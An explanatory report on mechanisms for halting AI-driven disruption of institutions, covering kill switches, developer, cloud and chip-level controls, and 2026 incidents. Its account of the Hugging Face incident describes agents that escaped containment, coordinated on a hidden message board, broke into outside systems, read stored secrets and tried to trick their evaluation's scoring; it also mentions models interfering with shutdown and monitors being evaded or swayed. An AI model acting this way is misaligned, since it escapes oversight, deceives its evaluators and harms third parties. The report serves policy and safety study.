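# Halting AI-driven disruption of institutions: the mechanisms and who holds them

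## What it takes to halt and reverse a disruption

An AI-driven disruption occurs when an AI system interrupts or distorts an institution's normal work, such as deciding benefits, counting votes, judging cases or clearing trades. The institution may stay open throughout. For example, a benefits agency whose software refuses valid claims still sends out decision letters, but many of them are wrong.

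Halting a disruption means stopping the AI activity behind it. Politicians and journalists call an emergency means of doing this a kill switch, and several bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would require one. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a switch achieves very little unless somebody also has the legal power to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and the standing to have that evidence believed. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find the lawmakers' proposals unclear on who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when. The answers depend heavily on who is running the AI.

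### Who runs the AI

Sometimes the institution runs the AI system itself. A benefits agency that uses its own system to decide claims is both the deployer (the body that uses AI in its own work) and the operator (whoever runs that particular copy). Its managers can switch the system off, and they have the case files that would show something going wrong.

More often a supplier runs the model and the institution rents access. In that case, halting the model can itself disrupt the institution. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. British users lost the service without warning, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. In ITPro's *Preparing for an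 AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security firm Illumio said that work that depends on a model could stop overnight if the model became unavailable. Another executive quoted in the article expected smaller firms to suffer most, because they tend to depend on the same few models. When the AI is part of software that an institution has bought, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the institution's own head of IT should decide whether to halt it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question but does not answer it.

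In the remaining case, outsiders run the AI that affects the institution, as when a court receives thousands of AI-generated filings or an exchange receives orders from trading agents (AI systems that act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step). The institution has no contract with the operator and may not know who it is. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not ask the operator to shut the agents down until someone had identified the operator.

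### Halting and reversing

Halting an AI system stops its activity but does not undo its effects. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether it can be stopped. Similarly, any changes the agent has made to customer records remain until somebody corrects them.

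Reversing a disruption means undoing its effects, which can be done by a different body from the one that halted it. Australia's automated "robodebt" system issued false debt notices to citizens. The government stopped raising debts by the disputed method, and a federal court later set aside a debt the system had raised. Some effects take far longer to undo than to cause. In one of Perez's hypothetical failures, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Somebody stops the agent, but the plants need days to return to capacity, and the population has no other water in the meantime.

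A halt can also cause damage. Perez compares agents to chemical plants, which trained staff shut down in a set order because an abrupt shutdown may release the pressure or gas they were trying to contain. A stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions still in transit, and a clean halt requires dealing with each of them. An institution that has handed its daily work to the AI also needs a manual process or substitute system to do that work while the AI is off.

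### Capability and authority

Capability is the technical power to stop a system. Authority is the legal right to stop it or to order others to. A body often has only one of the two. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's machines in minutes but may have no legal right to do so, while a judge can order a halt but has no access to the machines.

Perez tried to measure whether authority or technology is usually missing, using 1,213 reported cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI systems. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible but not in place, which Perez attributes to a lack of authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126.

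The exact split is uncertain. Two language models from rival companies did the first coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. Perez's rules also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority by convention, which raises authority's share. The database covers only reported incidents, so it is less likely to include quiet, successful halts. Still, authority's share is highest in the kinds of harm closest to institutional disruption, at 92% for economic harms and 90% for societal ones. The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. Among the 35 such cases where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in only five, although most of the 35 involved vehicles and robots rather than software agents. The study therefore doesn't show that new legal powers alone would be enough.

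### From the chip to the case file

To see where a halt can take hold, it helps to follow a model from the hardware to the institution's records. A model is a very large file of numbers, its parameters, which the developer sets during training. To use it, somebody loads the file onto specialised chips in a data centre and runs it, a process that engineers call inference. The company that runs the model, whether the developer or a cloud host, usually gives customers access through a programming interface, a channel over which a customer's software sends in text and gets text back. (If the developer has published the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and this channel drops out.)

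The agent software, or harness, is on the customer's side. It passes instructions to the model, keeps a memory of earlier steps, holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that open accounts and databases, and carries out the actions the model requests. Perez explains that when a model "sends" an email, it produces only a request, and the harness does the sending. The last link in the chain is the institution's own records, such as the benefit file, the court docket or the payment ledger.

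Disabling one AI model does not always stop a disruption, because the harness, the code that runs the model, can switch to another from a different company or country. In the USA TODAY explainer *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and may sit on several computers at once, so Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

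Perez is less pessimistic about the same software, because the program that acts on a model's output is conventional software, and revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. Perez and Nguyen largely have different goals in mind. Nguyen is discussing how to remove an agent from everywhere it runs on the internet. An institution that only wants an agent out of its own payment system can close one account, which is much easier, provided that it knows which account and the agent has not acquired others.

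### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides this chain into intervention levels, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch there but don't have to be the technology's developers or owners. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. The chip and network rows below use the paper's own examples, and the other rows extend the same pattern to the rest of the chain.

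| Level | Usual owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |
| Network | Network operator | Block one internet address for a time | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Hosting and programming interface | Developer or cloud host | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone |
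| Agent software | Whoever runs the agent | Revoke one credential | Shut down the program |
| Records and payments | The institution | Hold one type of decision | Take the whole system offline |

Broad actions cause more collateral damage, so the sensible choice depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues list filtering addresses, limiting API access, blocking harnesses and disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and therefore more coordination between owners. In the scheme, an "owner" is whoever is able to carry out a shutdown. Whether the law allows an owner to do so unasked, or requires it when an official demands it, is a separate question.

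### Five steps, and what each delay costs

To halt a disruption, somebody has to detect it, trace it to a source, decide what to do, carry out the decision and verify that it worked.

Detection is hard when the harm consists of many small errors. One wrongful refusal of a benefit looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a pattern across hundreds of files points to the software. Tracing means finding out which system is responsible, who runs it and where. Someone with authority then decides on a measure, ideally the least disruptive one that will work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to establish, before they deploy an agent, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

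Execution, the step that the words "kill switch" bring to mind, can also fail. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centres running when two recent events cut them off from the electricity grid. Verification catches such failures. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. It reports that, for this reason, the cyber security centre says emergency controls may have to stop an agent's own processes and also cut its network access and its links to the machines running its model.

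While the first four steps are under way the harm goes on. If it arrives at a steady rate, the amount left to undo is simple to calculate:

**harm to be reversed = rate of harm × (time to detect + trace + decide + execute)**

Time spent verifying a halt adds to the total only if the halt failed, because the harm then continued during those hours.

Suppose a benefits agency's system starts to issue 2,000 wrong decisions an hour. Staff need 6 hours to detect the fault and trace it, managers need 3 hours to decide, and technicians need half an hour to switch the system off. In those 9.5 hours, the system issues 19,000 wrong decisions. If caseworkers can redo 500 a day, reversing them all will take 38 working days.

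Of the 19,000 decisions, 12,000 accumulate during detection and tracing, 6,000 while managers decide and 1,000 during execution. An instantaneous switch would therefore prevent about 5% of the damage. Halving the time for detection and tracing would prevent 6,000 decisions, as many as if the managers decided instantly. It would also help if a duty officer could hold back nine in ten decisions as soon as staff had traced the fault. The rate would then drop to 200 an hour for the remaining 3.5 hours, and the total would be 12,700.

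These proportions come from invented numbers, and other disruptions will have different slow steps. The 2026 episodes suggest that execution is often not the slowest step. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its model down in June, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a constant rate. If the harm spreads or speeds up, as it can in a market, each hour brings more damage than the one before, and a slow decision adds more damage than its share of the total time suggests.

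### When a holder is reliable

A holder is the person or body able to use a halting mechanism, which is any technical, legal or organisational means of stopping an AI system or its effects. From here on, a holder counts as reliable if it meets four conditions:

- it can know that the disruption is happening and what is causing it;
- it may act, because it has the authority or can get it;
- it can act in time, before the harm outgrows what anyone can reverse;
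- it can do so without causing greater harm than it prevents.

The conditions have to be judged separately for each holder and each disruption. In July 2026, Hugging Face met them for defending its own systems but not for shutting down the agents. A developer may be able to cut off a benefits agency within minutes but have no way to tell that the agency's decisions are wrong. The last condition rules out many of the broadest measures. An executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services together, so shutting everything down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's withdrawal of two models did affect all their users because the company had no narrower way to comply.

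Even a holder that meets all four conditions may do nothing. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, though beside them was a marked stop button that anyone could press. Perez uses the man's death to show that having the means and permission to act does not make people decide to act. AI systems often present a further obstacle because the party best able to stop the system may be earning money from it.

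## What AI developers can switch off

When a developer hosts its own model, every customer's requests pass through software it controls, so it can cut off one customer, one function or the whole model without anyone else's help. There is no single button for this, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, because a powerful AI system runs across many computers at once. Companies therefore build controls in layers. For example, Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division, lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account.

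### From one account to the whole model

The table lists a developer's main controls, starting with the narrowest.

| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | One customer's use of the model | Other customers' use, and the suspended customer's agent software, which may switch to another supplier |
| Throttle (limit the number of requests) | Part of the volume | The same kinds of error at a slower pace |
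| Disable a capability, such as web browsing | One way of acting on the outside world | Everything else the model does |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Access to whatever those credentials open | The agent itself, and any access it has by other means |
| Restore an earlier version | Faults that the newer version introduced | Faults common to both versions, and the effects of past outputs |
| Stop inference | All output from that model on the developer's servers | Other models, copies elsewhere and actions already under way |

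Suspension works well when the developer has identified a malicious customer. If the customer is a benefits agency whose software refuses valid claims, suspension stops the correct decisions along with the wrong ones, and the agency immediately has to process claims by hand. Throttling is less disruptive, but it helps more with excessive volume than with errors. A throttled system that wrongly refuses one claim in ten will still refuse the same proportion, although caseworkers will have more time to catch the mistakes.

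Disabling a capability works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. OpenAI blocked direct internet access for the agents in its July 2026 tests, but they got online through an internal service that had its own connection.

Revoking credentials has a similar weakness, and a developer can cancel only the credentials it issued, such as the key a customer's software uses to reach the model. The institution controls the password to its payment system, and other companies control the logins to their own websites. The consultant Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that a firm can take its own agent offline, but the provider remains responsible for the underlying model. A security executive interviewed by IT Brew recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent loses access even if nobody remembers to revoke them.

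Stopping inference is the broadest control and affects every user of the model, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models did in June 2026. Researchers have reported that some models interfered with shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests, so developers have reason to keep these controls out of an agent's reach.

### A rollback in April 2025

OpenAI used one of the middle controls on a very large scale in 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed doubtful ideas, and users soon complained in public. OpenAI said in a May 2 post that its staff first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, late on April 27. On April 28 they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

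This halt was easier than most because users could see the fault for themselves, it had arrived with a dated update, and OpenAI ran every copy of the model and still had the old version. Some of OpenAI's testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good.

An institution that had drafted decisions with the faulty version would still have had to review them after the rollback.

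### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Some safeguards were off so that the evaluation could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, without being told to, they set up a shared message board on an internal service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

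OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents most often joined to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could trick it. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, accounted for roughly 5%.

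All the agents were running in evaluations that OpenAI had launched and no customer depended on, so developers will rarely face a disruption that is easier to stop.

**Detection.** The first signs came in late May, well before the attack, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, and responders correctly linked it to an ExploitGym run. But the on-call staff wrongly advised that the run did not need to stop.

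A week later, on July 4, the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had allowed the takeover. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

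**Tracing.** The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems, but nobody yet connected this activity with Hugging Face.

While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already revoked two during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. The attack had begun nine days earlier. Because each company had only part of the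 evidence, neither could have made the link as quickly alone.

**Deciding and stopping.** Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders acted on what the agents were doing inside OpenAI, before anyone had traced the Hugging Face attack. Investigating the alert, deciding to stop the runs and starting to do so took hours, whereas tracing the outside attack took days.

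**Verification.** OpenAI took longer still to make sure that everything was off, even on its own systems. On July 20 responders blocked new ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model and its derivatives. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more little-used version from the same family, the last it has reported.

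These times come from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not check them. The investigators took no payment, but Greenblatt explains that the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The independent evidence is therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on how well the company stopped them.

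### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least knew somebody had attacked it, but Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had no such warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare data portal on June 19, and the company had logged the access by August 12. It emailed the agency on September 10, and staff saw the message the next day.

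54 days passed between the access and OpenAI's record of it, and another 29 before the company told the agency. The second delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already had the information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

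Late notification most hinders efforts to reverse the harm, because an institution can't close the gap, check its records or warn anyone whose information was exposed until it learns of the breach. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, some of it non-public, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

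### OpenAI's revised response system

OpenAI described its changes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The new system relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI model checks the written reasoning that another model produces as it works. OpenAI already monitored much of its research this way, but not the evaluations behind the July incident. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, its newest and most capable line, the requirement covers all use with tools.

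When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

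The most useful change may be that a genuine alert now leads to a pause by default, provided that the monitor ranks it as severe, so staff no longer have to make a case for stopping. On June 27, staff knew that the alert was genuine and which evaluation had caused it, yet they let the run continue.

Goryachev notes that the 30 minutes cover only checking the alert, and that OpenAI has published no figure for the total time from the first alert to stopping the agent. If notification and checking each take the full half hour, an hour passes before anyone has to pause the agent. That would still be far quicker than the response on July 19.

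A developer's ability to halt an incident depends on its monitor detecting it. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor's ability to recognise these behaviours after the incident, so the estimate may not hold for an unfamiliar kind of incident. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitors ten times against 40 simulated attacks designed to test them. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

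METR had a related problem when it used AI models to analyse the July transcripts. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed the models, and he called the analysis "very credulous". An automatic shutdown based on such a monitor could miss an agent that gives a plausible reason for its actions.

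A false alarm that shuts down a research evaluation wastes some computing time and perhaps an experiment, but one that shuts down a model an agency uses to pay benefits could delay the payments. Fully automatic shutdown therefore makes most sense for the developer's internal work, where a mistaken stop does little harm to anyone else.

OpenAI also monitors its models for misconduct, such as deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. A benefits system that misreads a rule may show none of these.

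### The pauses of August and September 2026

A developer can also stop work on future models. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its security. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

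The next pause came within weeks. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 after tightening its controls and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Internal use of those models restarted the same day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, so both pauses are over.

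Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environment. The results listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found, according to The Straits Times. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

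OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training, what the pause would cover and when the work was safe to resume. A training pause offers little help to an institution already in difficulty. It reduces the chance that a research model will escape, but released models keep answering customers' requests during the pause.

### Access, logs and incentives

A developer can see more of what its own agents do than any outsider can. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have seen. OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A victim can often block an intruder, but usually only the developer or operator can find out what else the same agents have done and to whom.

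The developer also decides how much of this to share. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, told the paper that nobody can know how unusual the incident was as long as reporting is voluntary.

It is harder to show that commercial motives delayed the halt itself. OpenAI had little revenue at stake in the ExploitGym runs, and it blames the delay on poor escalation and a failure to recognise early signals. It also accepted what it called significant cost and delays to its research when it paused training in August. But it restarted the cyber evaluations two days after finding that someone had taken control of an internal service, and it took four weeks to tell Services Australia what it had logged. Caution about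 incomplete facts or reluctance to publicise a failure could explain that four-week delay.

A developer would face more pressure to keep a released model running, because it would lose income and its customers would lose a service they rely on. The GPT-4o rollback is not enough to tell us how a developer would act under that pressure, because OpenAI had a working replacement ready, its users were asking for the change, and the product stayed online.

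Goryachev advises companies to specify in their contracts which shutdown decisions they will make and which the vendor will make. An institution could use the same negotiation to demand prompt notice of incidents. Such terms would protect an agency that buys a developer's model, but they would not have helped Services Australia, whose portal OpenAI's agents entered from outside.

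## Cloud providers, chips, networks and electricity

A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it runs itself. But every copy needs chips, a building to house them, a network connection and electricity, and other companies often supply these. These suppliers can cut off service whether or not the developer cooperates. Their controls are less precise than the developer's, because they know less about what the machines are doing.

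| Means of halting | Holder | What the holder can see | Likely speed once it decides | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a customer's service | Cloud provider | Identity, bills and hardware use | Minutes | Everything the customer runs there, including services for its own clients |
| Isolate machines or agents | Data-centre operator | Traffic and access requests, if it monitors them | Milliseconds if automatic (a vendor's claim) | Other work on the same machines |
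| Refuse a chip authorisation (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Which chip is asking | When the chip next needs permission | All work on that chip |
| Block traffic | Network operator, or the institution at its own boundary | Addresses and volume, but rarely the content | Minutes for one known address | Anything else at that address |
| Cut power | Electricity utility | How much electricity the site uses | Immediate, unless backup power takes over | Every customer in the building, and perhaps the neighbours |

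### The argument from concentration

This level attracts policymakers because few companies control the hardware. The most advanced models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and most AI companies rent that capacity because it is expensive to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they already require banks to check for money laundering and airlines to verify passengers' identities. A regulator could then reach the companies building the most powerful systems through a few providers.

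Chip production is also concentrated, in a few dozen advanced factories, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could halt dangerous AI development worldwide. The argument from concentration is strong for that purpose, because training a leading model takes a huge amount of hardware that is hard to hide.

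Control over computing is weaker against the disruption of an institution. An agent that floods a court with filings may need only a small fraction of one data centre's capacity. Heim and colleagues deliberately aim their scheme at the largest users of computing, which spares smaller customers the burden but also leaves them unmonitored by the scheme. Once a dangerous model exists, as Barnett and colleagues point out, limits on training matter less and authorities have to restrict inference. People who run models on private hardware don't need a cloud provider.

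Concentration also makes mistakes more damaging, since a provider that hosts a harmful workload may also host hospitals, banks and the institution that needs protecting. Many providers also have a stake in the outcome. Heim and colleagues note that leading AI companies either own large cloud businesses or have close partnerships with them, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A provider may therefore have to choose between halting a disruption and keeping one of its biggest customers.

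### Why a host often can't recognise harm

A cloud provider knows at least who pays the bill and how heavily the customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use such data to work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the work has used. Without the customer's code and data, it can't establish finer details, such as what data the customer used to train a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

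Harmful and harmless work can look identical on the two measures a cloud provider has, the type of workload and the amount of computing. Suppose two benefits agencies rent the same number of chips to run the same model on similar numbers of claims. One agency's system works properly and the other's refuses valid claims. Both run inference and use the same amount of computing. The difference is in the decision letters, which the provider can't read and couldn't judge without knowing benefits law.

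Some harms are easier for providers to spot. Heim and colleagues mention that a provider might disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. Such a system would produce unusual traffic as it copied itself from machine to machine, whereas a wrongly refused claim produces the same traffic as one decided correctly.

Providers could inspect customers' data more closely, but courts, hospitals and businesses have good reasons to keep that data confidential. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects data from the host even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. For example, a customer might prove that it had run a required test, though this would not show that its decisions were right.

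Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because harmful workloads are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 AI workloads, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 109 workloads, about 100 of them harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest a milder first response than cutting off every flagged workload, in which the provider limits a suspicious customer's computing while it investigates.

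### Cutting off a cloud customer

A cloud provider controls the machines, so it can deny access without technical help from the customer or the developer. It might do so because a regulator requires it, or because the customer has broken the provider's terms of service, which Heim and colleagues suggest expanding to cover AI safety.

A cloud provider's customer is often a software company with clients of its own. If the company serves forty public agencies from one account, ending service to that account disrupts all forty, even if only one has a faulty system. Customers can make a narrower shutdown possible, but they have to set it up before anything goes wrong. A DigiCert executive interviewed by IT Brew recommends giving each agent workload its own identity on the cloud platform, so that an administrator can withdraw one agent's access and leave the others running.

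When a provider ends a customer's service, it stops only the work that it hosts. The customer can move to another provider, or split the work among several so that none of them sees all of it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to standardise their reporting and many countries to adopt the scheme, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest.

In an emergency, a provider's records may be more useful than its power to end a service. A host that can match an internet address to a paying customer could shorten a search like the one that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, working out who was responsible was key to shaping the international response.

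### NVIDIA's Sentry

Data-centre operators can stop individual AI agents without ending a whole cloud service, and the chip company NVIDIA now sells hardware for this. It introduced Sentry on September 28, 2026, after several AI agents had escaped their test environments. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as a watchdog that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, on the path between an agent and its model. A companion program, OpenShell, confines each agent and enforces rules about which files and networks it may use. If an agent tries to break out, Sentry can quarantine and stop it.

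The separate processor matters because an agent that takes over a server could disable a monitor running on the same machine. Sentry should keep working even then, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*. The design is meant to survive situations like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster.

NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats in milliseconds. In July, most of the hours OpenAI lost went to investigating and deciding what to do. Sentry saves that time only if it detects the problem and the operator has set its response in advance.

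That operator controls Sentry and sets its rules, so a government or a victim cannot use it to stop somebody else's agent. Sentry also requires supported hardware. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect everything an agent might do wrong. Like OpenAI's monitors, Sentry would probably miss a benefits system that refuses valid claims without breaking any access rule.

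### Chips that need permission to run

A more ambitious idea is to build the control into the AI chip itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop a chip remotely by refusing to authorise it. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism.

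Barnett and colleagues are more cautious about how close this is. They grade each measure by technological readiness, from "low" (no working prototype exists and important aspects are still undefined) to "high" (no technological hurdles remain). They give a high grade to controls applied at the data centre, and a low grade to controls built into chips and to software controls on what chips may run. They call these grades preliminary, and their account may differ from the think tank's because some components exist but a complete, tamper-resistant system does not. For an incident in the next year or two, the data-centre operator is the more realistic holder of a way to halt the disruption.

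NVIDIA opposes any remote disabling of chips. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed location checks and startup restrictions for AI chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. NVIDIA responded to such concerns that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

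NVIDIA argues mainly that hackers and hostile governments could seize any built-in switch. A single flaw could then disable chips in many places at once, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and AI data centres. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the built-in access undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA would rather offer optional software that the chip's owner controls. Sentry fits this position because the operator decides whether it stops an agent.

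Security specialists have answered part of the objection by saying that a chip can verify its location without compromising its integrity or its users' confidentiality, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But a location check doesn't switch anything off, so this does little to defend a remote off switch. A better defence is that the operating licence would be public rather than secret, and that the proposal concerns cutting-edge AI chips, which leaves out many of the devices on NVIDIA's list. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers that Washington can't disable their hardware. But it is still right that the switch would give attackers a single target, because anyone who stole or misused the power to issue licences could shut down many data centres at once.

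### Finding the chips

Location tracking has advanced faster than remote disabling, mostly because the US government wants to stop AI chip smuggling. When NVIDIA first released its fleet-monitoring software, it was optional for customers and could report a chip's location but not disable the chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

NVIDIA has since required non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

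NVIDIA's method for locating its AI chips relies on a digital certificate that each chip carries from the factory. The chip uses it to sign readings such as its temperature, power use and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, NVIDIA's servers check the signature, and US export inspectors can compare the result with the site on the export licence. The delay gives a rough idea of the chip's distance from a server, because signals take longer to travel farther. PC Gamer doubts, in *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, that this could narrow a location down further than the country.

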